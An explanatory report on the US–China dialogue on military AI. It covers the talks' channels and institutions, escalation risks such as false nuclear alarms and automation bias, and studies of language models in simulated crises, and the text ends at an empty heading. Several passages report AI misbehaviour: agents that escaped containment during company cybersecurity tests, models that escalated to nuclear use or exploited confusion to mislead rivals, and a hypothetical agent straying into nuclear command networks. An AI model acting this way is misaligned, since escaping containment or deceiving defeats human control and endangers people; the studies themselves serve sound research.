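# Dialogue between the United States and China on the risks of military AI

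## What is the United States–China dialogue on military AI?

The United States–China dialogue on military AI is a loose set of talks about how the two countries' armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) and how to keep that use from starting a war between them or worsening a crisis. AI is software that does work that once required human judgement, such as recognising a warship in a photograph or drafting a plan. Most of it learns from large amounts of data. Military AI is any such software used by armed forces, in anything from spare-parts scheduling to weapons. Scholars and former officials from the two countries began discussing its dangers in 2019, and the governments began doing so in 2023.

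The dialogue takes place through several separate channels. The two presidents raise the subject at summits, and experts discuss it in private meetings. The governments also touch on it in a general AI dialogue under the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and they expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

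After the latest meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention its military use. Such differences are common because much of the official record consists of readouts, the short summaries that each government publishes after a meeting, and the two governments often choose to include different things.

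The United States and China both worry about AI's role in decisions on nuclear weapons, which gives them a reason to talk, but each also wants the military advantages of AI, which gives them a reason to hold back. Lonergan (2026) describes both motives in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* and points to a 2021 Chinese position paper, which warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts.

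### What armed forces use AI for

The military uses of AI that matter for the talks fall into four groups. These exclude office software, which has little bearing on war and peace.

Intelligence and targeting is probably the easiest military use of AI to picture. Satellites, drones and listening posts collect far more than analysts can look at. Software searches the images and signals for anything resembling a missile launcher or a ship, compares it with earlier sightings, and can list the results as proposed targets. An officer then accepts or rejects them. Lonergan notes that AI tools have already been used on the battlefield in Ukraine and the Middle East.

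A decision-support system gives commanders assessments or recommendations but does not act on them. It might estimate what an opposing fleet is about to do or compare possible responses. Decision support overlaps with targeting, since a list of targets is also a recommendation. But it also covers broader questions, such as whether an attack is coming, and its users are higher in the chain of command.

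An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that a distant pilot steers and fires is not autonomous, however much software it carries. Autonomous weapons have existed for decades. American warships have carried the Phalanx gun since 1980, and when its crew switches it to automatic, it finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles by itself, because a sailor would be too slow. AI could enable new weapons to pick out many kinds of target over a wide area, far from the people who launched them.

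The last group is the systems around nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. AI can be used at many points before anyone makes a decision, for instance to interpret signals from early-warning satellites. A president could keep sole power to order a launch and still rely on software to judge whether an attack is under way. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, considers a complete ban on AI in these systems unrealistic. He suggests examining the systems, and the conflicts in which a state might use them, step by step to identify specific risks.

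Human control, the requirement that a person makes a decision or can stop it, comes up in all four groups. The two governments have published no shared definition of the term, so it is unclear whether a Phalanx is under human control because a sailor switched it on, or outside it because no sailor approves the shot. Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen allow either interpretation. In a single sentence he spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" and then of a bar on autonomy for "major military actions", a much smaller set.

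### Official talks, track 1.5 and track two

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In official talks, also called track one, serving officials speak for their governments and can make commitments on their behalf. At the meeting in New York on 20 September 2026, for example, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the two delegations, and the American side proposed a channel for each country to notify the other of AI-related incidents that affect national security. Within a week, the two presidents had agreed to set one up.

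The public learned very little about the meeting. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI part of the day in one sentence: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry added that this had been the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials of the two governments had already met about AI outside that mechanism, in Geneva in May 2024.

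Track two dialogues bring together scholars, former officials and retired officers who do not speak for their governments. The longest-running one on this subject began in October 2019, when the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing convened experts on AI and national security. Because participants cannot make commitments for a state, they are freer to work through imagined crises and unfinished proposals, and to publish under their own names.

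Sun, who works at the Tsinghua centre, sees track two as a way to keep communication going and to build a consensus among experts that may later support official talks. The format also lets participants raise ideas that would amount to policy announcements if a minister wrote them. In his own article, for example, Sun raises the idea of extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems. He acknowledges that the definition and scope are unsettled and suggests that track two could start work on them.

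Track 1.5 dialogue falls between the two, with serving officials joining the scholars in a private capacity. For more than a decade, until 2019, the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, ran such meetings on nuclear weapons with Chinese partners. Officials and military officers took part alongside academics, so a government could hear how the other side received an idea without formally proposing it. None of the participants could make binding commitments. Afterwards, the Pacific Forum published a summary that did not attribute remarks to individuals.

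### Confidence-building and arms control

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or a promise to give notice of a military exercise, that reduces misunderstanding without changing either side's forces. Arms control is an agreement that limits weapons or their use, usually with some way to check compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union used both. They set up a hotline, and in 1987 they signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that required both countries to destroy a whole class of them with inspectors present.

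By this test, the current talks are confidence-building. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed at the Washington summit of September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent also spoke of sharing methods for testing AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each step would give one government information about the other. Lonergan observes that the planned dialogue and channel would not restrain AI development in either country or shift the balance of power between them, and that they have no means of enforcement or of verification, which is checking, by inspection or other evidence, that a state does what it promised.

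The statements about human control are harder to classify, but for now they are better read as declarations of intent, closer to confidence-building than to a treaty. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent describes the Shenzhen understanding as a rule that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Both sound like arms-control limits on the use of force, but neither government has offered the other a way to check them, and an outsider cannot easily see whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or simply approved it.

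Sun says the two governments have gone no further because nuclear forces are too sensitive for much openness, verification is hard, and neither side trusts the other enough. He would rather deepen the principles already agreed on than rush into substantive military talks.

US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, are separate from the talks, though newspapers often report the two together. The controls limit what China can build, but the United States imposes them without China's agreement. The US Commerce Department tightened them on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

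### The institutions on each side

On the American side, the White House prepares the presidents' meetings and publishes the results. It also named the new talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House announcement that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The Chinese release, summarised in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), uses the name "AI dialogue". Both names refer to the 2026 AI dialogue.

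The Treasury leads those talks, which is a bit odd for a subject that includes national security. The likely explanation is that AI was added to the agenda of officials who were already meeting about the trade war. In May 2025 the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* named Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, to continue the tariff negotiations with He Lifeng. In Geneva in 2024, by contrast, the State Department and the White House's National Security Council had shared the lead.

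The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025) has its own channels to the Chinese military. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren name three that the two countries could adapt to military AI: the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 (MMCA), under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea and in the air; the Defense Policy Coordination Talks between defence officials; and the Defense Telephone Link, a hotline.

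China's foreign ministry led the delegation to Geneva and usually speaks for the government on the dialogue. It published the Chinese account of the May 2026 Beijing summit, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Five days after the summit talks, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent had already said so, The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reported.

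The dialogue has since moved to the economic side of the Chinese government. Vice Premier He Lifeng leads it, and the commerce ministry reports on it because it takes place within the trade consultations. *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report by the state broadcaster's CCTV News, identifies He and Bessent as the two leads for the New York exchange on AI.

He has no authority over China's armed forces, and Bessent has none over America's. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi chairs, and not to the State Council. The two men at the head of the AI dialogue therefore cannot change how either military uses AI. Only the two presidents have authority over both the AI talks and the armed forces. The Chinese release of September 2026 lists the AI dialogue as one of eight outcomes and presents a planned memorandum between the two militaries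 on crisis communication separately, "in addition to" the eight.

### Chronology

AI stayed on the agenda between the United States and China after the change of American president. Trump and Xi held their first meeting of Trump's second term in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *President Xi Jinping Speaks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2025). Sun writes that both sides then said they would continue to cooperate on AI.

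- October 2019: American and Chinese experts hold the first track-two meeting on AI and national security.
- November 2023: Biden and Xi, meeting in Woodside, California, agree to open government talks on AI.
- May 2024: Officials of the two governments hold their first talks on AI in Geneva.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
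- October 2025: Trump and Xi meet in Busan.
- 14 May 2026: Trump and Xi hold talks in Beijing during the visit that produces the agreement on an AI dialogue.
- 19 May 2026: China's foreign ministry confirms that agreement.
- 20 September 2026: Bessent and He discuss AI in New York alongside trade.
- 23–25 September 2026: Xi visits Washington, where he and Trump agree to set up the incident channel.
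- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agree to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

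## Which military uses of AI could cause or worsen a crisis between the two countries?

AI is more likely to start a crisis between the United States and China through an accident or a mistaken assessment than by launching a nuclear weapon on its own. Software may steer a ship, pick out a target or report an attack long before a president has to make any decision about nuclear weapons, and the other country may interpret an error in any of these tasks as a hostile act.

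AI can cause escalation, meaning a step up to more dangerous or violent action, in five ways. A drone can malfunction near the other side's forces. Software can speed up decisions so much that people have no time to think. Operators can trust a machine too much. A warning system can report a nuclear attack that is not happening. A cyber operation can reach nuclear command systems or lead its victim to blame the wrong country. The false nuclear warning is by far the worst of these, while the drone accident is probably the most likely and the easiest to contain.

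### A drone that malfunctions

An autonomous vehicle can malfunction because a sensor ices over, a radio link drops, or the software encounters a kind of boat that was not in its training data. If the vehicle then hits something or opens fire, there is no crew aboard to explain, and the other side has to guess whether the cause was a fault, a reckless local commander or an order from the top. Even the owner may need hours to find out what happened, and may not want to admit that its weapon is defective. If the other side shoots back in the meantime, the owner will see the attack as unprovoked because it did not order the first act.

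*Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, gives the example of a collision between two countries' autonomous drone ships. It argues that talks could help each side tell an accident from an intended use.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame, an exercise in which people act out the decisions of a conflict. The 214 players had academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds and worked in 48 teams. They advised the American president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where a US carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese maritime militia vessels. After the first round, a new AI weapon malfunctioned and caused casualties among the Chinese crews, and the teams had to plan what to do next.

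Teams that had been aggressive in the first round were aggressive again 94% of the time. Of the teams that had begun by de-escalating, 65% turned aggressive after the misfire. The game cannot show how many would have done so without the misfire, because every team experienced it and some also faced a China that was itself escalating. The players were on the American side and knew that the weapon had failed, while Chinese leaders would face a harder judgement because they would not know this.

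There is some reason to expect restraint after the loss of a drone, because no one aboard dies. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought killing people over an unmanned aircraft would be disproportionate. A president would find it much harder to hold back if a drone killed sailors.

### Less time to decide

The Maven Smart System is American software that combines images and other data to identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000. The paper adds that in the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

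When both forces have such software, its speed puts pressure on commanders. Each side knows that the other could find and hit its ships within minutes. A commander who waits for a second opinion may lose the ships, so firing first looks safer, and officers start asking for permission to act before a crisis begins. Political leaders lose the time in which they might have telephoned each other. This worry is not only American. Qi (2026), who teaches at Peking University, warns in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that a battlefield at this speed could slip out of commanders' control and turn an isolated incident into a confrontation that is hard to contain.

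Leaders have needed time to deliberate in past crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites 43 hours of recorded meetings among President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

However, if faster software cuts two hours from an assessment, a commander could use that time to check the result. Whether that happens depends on orders and on how much the commander fears the other side's speed. In the Iran war, the United States seems to have used much of the time saved to attack faster. Kahn and colleagues call such software a key part of how American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

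### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. An operator may act on a wrong recommendation, or may fail to act because the machine raised no alert. In a standoff, an officer with ten seconds to decide could approve a shot at an aircraft that the system has wrongly labelled hostile. The other side would have lost a pilot and would have no reason to believe that a software error was the cause.

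In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace the accidents partly to the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of leaving it on automatic settings.

Horowitz and Kahn measured the bias by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the advice was wrong. In the rounds with advice, people changed their answers 23% of the time.

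People with the least background in AI changed their minds on an algorithm's advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore be riskier than none, but the differences are modest, and switching was often right because the advice was often correct.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves:

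| | Followed wrong AI advice | Rejected correct AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 3.9% | 44.4% |
| Young members of the public | 9.0% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did, which is encouraging and may reflect their training. But the cadets took the test in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, when fewer people had used AI. Nobody in either group was tired, frightened or responsible for a ship, and neither experiment tested PLA officers.

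Both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. This may partly reflect confidence in a first answer, but rejecting good advice can also be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

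All this makes the human involvement that Bessent described after Shenzhen a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

### A false alarm of nuclear attack

Nuclear early warning relies on satellites that detect the heat of a rocket and radars that track it. AI could help distinguish missile launches from reflections, space launches and faults. But even with a very good system, most alarms are false because real attacks are so rare.

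Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system catches 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in 100,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is about 1%, though most people would guess that one is almost certainly under way.

To see why, imagine ten million days. On 100 of them there is an attack, and the system catches 99. On the other 9,999,900 days there is no attack, but on one in 1,000 of those the alarm sounds anyway, which makes about 10,000 false alarms. So the alarm sounds about 10,099 times, and 99 of those alarms are real. As a formula:

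P(attack given alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

Changing one assumption at a time shows what would help:

| Assumption changed | Chance that an alarm means a real attack |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The system catches every real attack | 1% |
| False alarms come on one day in 10,000 | 9% |
| A second, independent system of the same quality also raises the alarm | 91% |
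| The chance of an attack that day is one in 100 | 91% |

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a submarine may take less. After detection and briefing, a commander might have a few minutes left to decide. The commander should use them to seek confirmation from an independent source, since a single alarm is weak evidence and a retaliatory launch cannot be taken back. Two AI models trained on the same data, or two screens showing the same corrupted satellite feed, can make the same mistake, in which case the second alarm adds almost no evidence.

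The figure for a day of high tension is the most troubling, because a false alarm is then both most convincing and most dangerous. If a commander believes that an attack has a one in 100 chance that day, the same alarm means a 91% chance that an attack is under way. That belief may be sound, but it may also come from a decision-support system that has overestimated the other side's hostility. False alarms may become more frequent, too, as forces move about and jam each other's signals.

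In September 1983, a tense time in the Cold War, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would probably involve more than five missiles. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. It is unclear how well AI could reason this way in an unfamiliar situation. There is no data from a real nuclear missile attack to train it on, so developers would have to use tests and simulations.

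A false signal can also be deliberate. Qi lists several threats that could mislead leaders who rely on AI, including tampering, cyberattacks and deepfakes (fake video or audio made with AI). An attacker could cause a crisis by making leaders believe that a launch had happened, without controlling any weapons.

Qi connects the danger to each side's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. AI can help one country find the other's missile launchers, which makes a disarming first strike more tempting. The weaker side may then feel it must use its weapons or lose them. China has the smaller arsenal, so this worry is greater in Beijing. The fear of losing their missiles also gives leaders a reason to act on a doubtful alarm, which they could wait out if they expected the missiles to survive.

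### Cyber operations that reach too far

Military networks often serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An early-warning satellite can watch for a nuclear attack and also support missile defence in a conventional war, and one communications link may carry orders for both kinds of forces.

Suppose that American operators send an AI agent, software that carries out many steps by itself, into a Chinese regional command network. The agent moves between computers faster than the operators can follow and ends up in a system that also serves nuclear forces. Chinese technicians who find it cannot tell whether it is there to spy or to cut communications with the missiles before an attack, because both operations start with the same steps. Leaders who fear losing contact with their missiles may put them on higher alert. American satellites would show the alert but not the reason for it. The same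 could happen with the countries reversed.

The victim of a cyberattack may also blame the wrong country. Hackers route attacks through foreign computers and reuse one another's tools, so a third country or a criminal group could make an attack look Chinese or American. AI makes this worse mainly by making attacks faster and more numerous, which leaves defenders with more intrusions to trace and less time for each.

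CNAS raises the case of an AI system that attacks the wrong target. When introducing a later study, it also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in summer 2026 that their AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations. These were company tests, not military operations, but they make it more plausible that an agent could stray beyond its assigned network. Neither CNAS nor Qi gives an example of an AI-driven intrusion into nuclear command, so this route to a crisis remains an inference.

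### Language models in simulated crises

Much of the recent experimental work tests language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In 2023, the Pentagon was trying out five of them for military planning. A language model is unlikely to be given authority to launch nuclear weapons, since seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep that authority. But it could still write the assessment or the list of options that a leader reads, as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out.

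In an early experiment, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five language models each control all eight countries in an invented world for 14 simulated days. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade deals to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated to some degree, often in sudden jumps, and none significantly de-escalated over a simulation. In simulations that began without a conflict, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, but about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were nuclear, as were 7% of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without safety training. These models are now very old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would behave.

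Unusually, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people, running their Taiwan Strait wargame with three GPT models as well as the experts. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 matched the humans' frequency on 16, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another, and describing them all as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what they chose. These models are also old, but the result is a reason for caution about using a model to predict how particular Chinese or American leaders would behave.

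Payne tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

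Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games that it lost them all, but it won 75% of the games with a time limit, largely by escalating sharply. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

Payne also built in accidents, similar to the drone malfunction but with much larger weapons. In 86% of the games, the program replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one and told only the side whose action it had changed. Opponents could not tell the accidents from deliberate moves, and some models tried to exploit the confusion by letting a rival think they were reckless. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by pushing GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the top of the scale.

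Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Threats were far more common, and the combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so a model's country of origin did not reliably predict its behaviour.

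The answers were also inconsistent. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that the next answer might differ.

The language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to make the last move in a game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was ahead and had no need to strike, it launched in 93% of runs if told to reason in English and 37% if told to reason in Japanese, from the same English prompt. Touchent did not test Chinese, which would be the obvious next step.

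Three of the studies tested GPT-5.2, and comparing them gives a rough idea of how far these results can be trusted. The model launched in all of Touchent's English-language runs, used nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's tournament, and chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. These percentages measure different things, but a gap that wide must come largely from the design of the tests. In Touchent's game, a launch guaranteed victory and retaliation was impossible. The leaders in Payne's tournament were fighting to win. Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation in a single situation.

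These experiments show that a model's advice can shift with a deadline, the language used or a second attempt at the same question. That alone is a good reason to keep models away from urgent nuclear decisions. The experiments don't measure the chance that a real command system would start a war. They included no allies, lawyers or sceptical generals, and nothing real was at stake. In most of them the model made the choice itself, whereas a real decision-support system would advise people who might ignore it. A military version would also have its own instructions, data and tools, and Jensen and colleagues say that such systems need separate testing.

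### How AI could steady a crisis

The same technology could make a crisis safer. In the false-alarm example, cutting false alarms by a factor of ten made each alarm about nine times as likely to be real. If AI can do that by recognising sunlight on clouds or a harmless space launch, leaders will less often have to decide how to respond to an attack that isn't happening. Better surveillance might also show that the other side is not preparing to attack, which is hard to prove in any other way.

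People also make mistakes without AI. The crew of the *Vincennes* would have done better to trust their computer, and software does not get tired. Models can be cautious, too. In the first round of Lamparth and colleagues' Taiwan Strait wargame, all three models were more likely than the human experts to hold fire unless fired upon, although two were also more likely to use the AI weapon for targeting. The researchers suggest that governments could use models to rehearse many more crises than human players have time for, to look for ways to avoid accidental escalation.

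This case is strongest for tools that add checks and slow decisions, such as a second, independent test of an alarm, and weaker for surveillance in general. A system that finds mobile missile launchers may reassure its owner, but it threatens the country whose launchers it finds. Even a perfectly accurate system could therefore make China less willing to wait in a crisis.

### What the two armed forces use today

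The public evidence on American use is fairly strong. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Bloomberg report from March 2026, say that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the war against Iran. CNAS says that American forces also integrated AI into their campaign against Venezuela. Neither account shows how often the software was wrong or how often officers overruled it, which are the figures needed to detect automation bias.

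The evidence on China is mostly about plans. Qi writes that AI is already widely integrated into both countries' weapons and support systems at the tactical level, but names no PLA system. Xi has called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces, whose basic modernisation is due by 2035. CNAS describes China's military AI ambitions as clear but "untested". The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no combat record with AI comparable to the American one. It is reasonable to infer from these plans, but not certain, that Chinese commanders would rely on AI for targeting in a war over Taiwan.

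Even less is public about the use of AI in nuclear forces. Kahn and colleagues list nuclear command and control among the areas into which armed forces are integrating algorithms, but do not say which countries are doing so. Qi says AI is embedded at many points in the systems that inform strategic decisions, but gives no examples. It is therefore unclear how far either country relies on AI to judge a missile warning.

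## What did the first official talks achieve, from 2023 to 2025?

The United States and China held only one official meeting on AI between 2023 and 2025, in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi endorsed a single sentence affirming that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It did not cover software that might be used to warn leaders of an attack, although a false alarm is the worst danger that AI brings to a crisis. After Lima, the two governments held no more AI talks until 2026.

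### Woodside, November 2023

Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* recounts that shortly before Biden and Xi met at Woodside on 15 November 2023, the *South China Morning Post* cited unnamed sources who expected a pledge to ban AI from autonomous weapons and from the control of nuclear warheads. Joe Wang, a former State Department official, expected less, predicting in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit". Other experts told the same outlet that nuclear command could be a key point of agreement.

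Presidents Biden and Xi agreed only to hold talks on AI. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they affirmed the need to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between the governments. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) announced the talks without mentioning risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one because it only listed AI with other subjects for cooperation, such as counter-narcotics. Neither the White House nor Xinhua connected AI with weapons, though the presidents restored contacts between their armed forces at the same summit.

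The governments did not set up formal discussions on AI in nuclear command, but Biden's aides said his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, would keep talking about it with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official.

### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments announced different agendas for Geneva. American officials told reporters that the talks would cover only risk and safety and would not aim for any particular result, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry announced a wider agenda and said both sides had agreed to it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) lists the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". For China, those other issues included American restrictions on its AI industry.

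Most of what the public knows about the meeting comes from two short readouts, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) and a Chinese foreign ministry text that the newsletter Geopolitechs translated.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
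| Other participants | Officials from the White House, State Department and Commerce Department | Officials from the ministries of science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office |
| Main points | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy; the two sides should keep lines of communication open | AI should serve people; the United Nations should lead on global rules |
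| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |

Neither government listed a defence ministry or a military command among the participants. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the meeting as focused on military uses of AI, but this is hard to reconcile with the official readouts, neither of which mentions them. The subject did come up, though probably as one danger among several. The Japan Times (2024) reported that roughly nine officials from each side talked for seven hours, and that both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer.

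The Chinese foreign ministry wrote that both sides saw opportunities and risks in AI and had recommitted to what the presidents agreed at the Woodside summit. The White House recorded no common conclusion. It called the discussion "candid and constructive", and diplomats tend to use "candid" when they have disagreed.

Four people who attended the Geneva talks described a disappointing day to the Los Angeles Times for its report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Sullivan told the paper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". He also thinks they sincerely found the more extreme dangers abstract, because China was concentrating on using AI in its economy.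 Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was as uninterested in the most advanced AI, or as unaware of its risks, as it claimed.

Some analysts blame the choice of delegates. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States sent technical experts, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that both sides lacked technical expertise. The readouts name only the leaders and the agencies, so they cannot settle the disagreement. But the agencies listed for China include its science and industry ministries, so Singer may overstate the contrast.

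These accounts are mostly American, and the meeting probably looked different from the Chinese side. China's foreign ministry had announced in advance that each government could raise its own concerns, and officials from the US Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, attended. Chinese officials may have thought it stranger to leave out the chips needed to build AI than to bring them up. Sun, writing from Tsinghua, calls the Geneva meeting a "cautious but meaningful step" that made AI a standing item on the two governments' agenda.

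Sullivan's own verdict is fairly close to Sun's. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that the Geneva talks produced no significant results but says that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed further work, though he does not list them.

### Why no second meeting followed

China's foreign ministry suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States on 17 July 2024, two months after Geneva. In November 2023 the two governments had held their first such talks in five years, according to VOA. They announced no further round, and in January 2024 a White House official was still urging China to respond to American ideas for reducing risks, according to AFP's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024).

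The ministry's stated reason was American arms sales to Taiwan, which it said had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). State Department spokesman Matthew Miller accused China of following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes continued (AFP, *US regrets China decision to suspend arms talks*, 2024). Kulacki suspects other reasons, including the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks (*China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, 2024). China was already slow to reply in January, which gives this some support because the ministry was complaining about arms sales in "recent months".

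China did not suspend the AI talks. When Sullivan met Wang in Beijing on 27 and 28 August, the two sides agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's meeting* (2024) mentions "next steps" on AI safety and risk but no second round.

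The governments never announced a date, and neither seems to have given a public reason. The American election, then ten weeks away, was probably a large part of it. Chinese officials who saw no urgency in the subject had little to gain from another long session with people who might be out of office by January. The two sides had also shown little interest in discussing the same things in Geneva.

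### How the two governments reached the Lima statement

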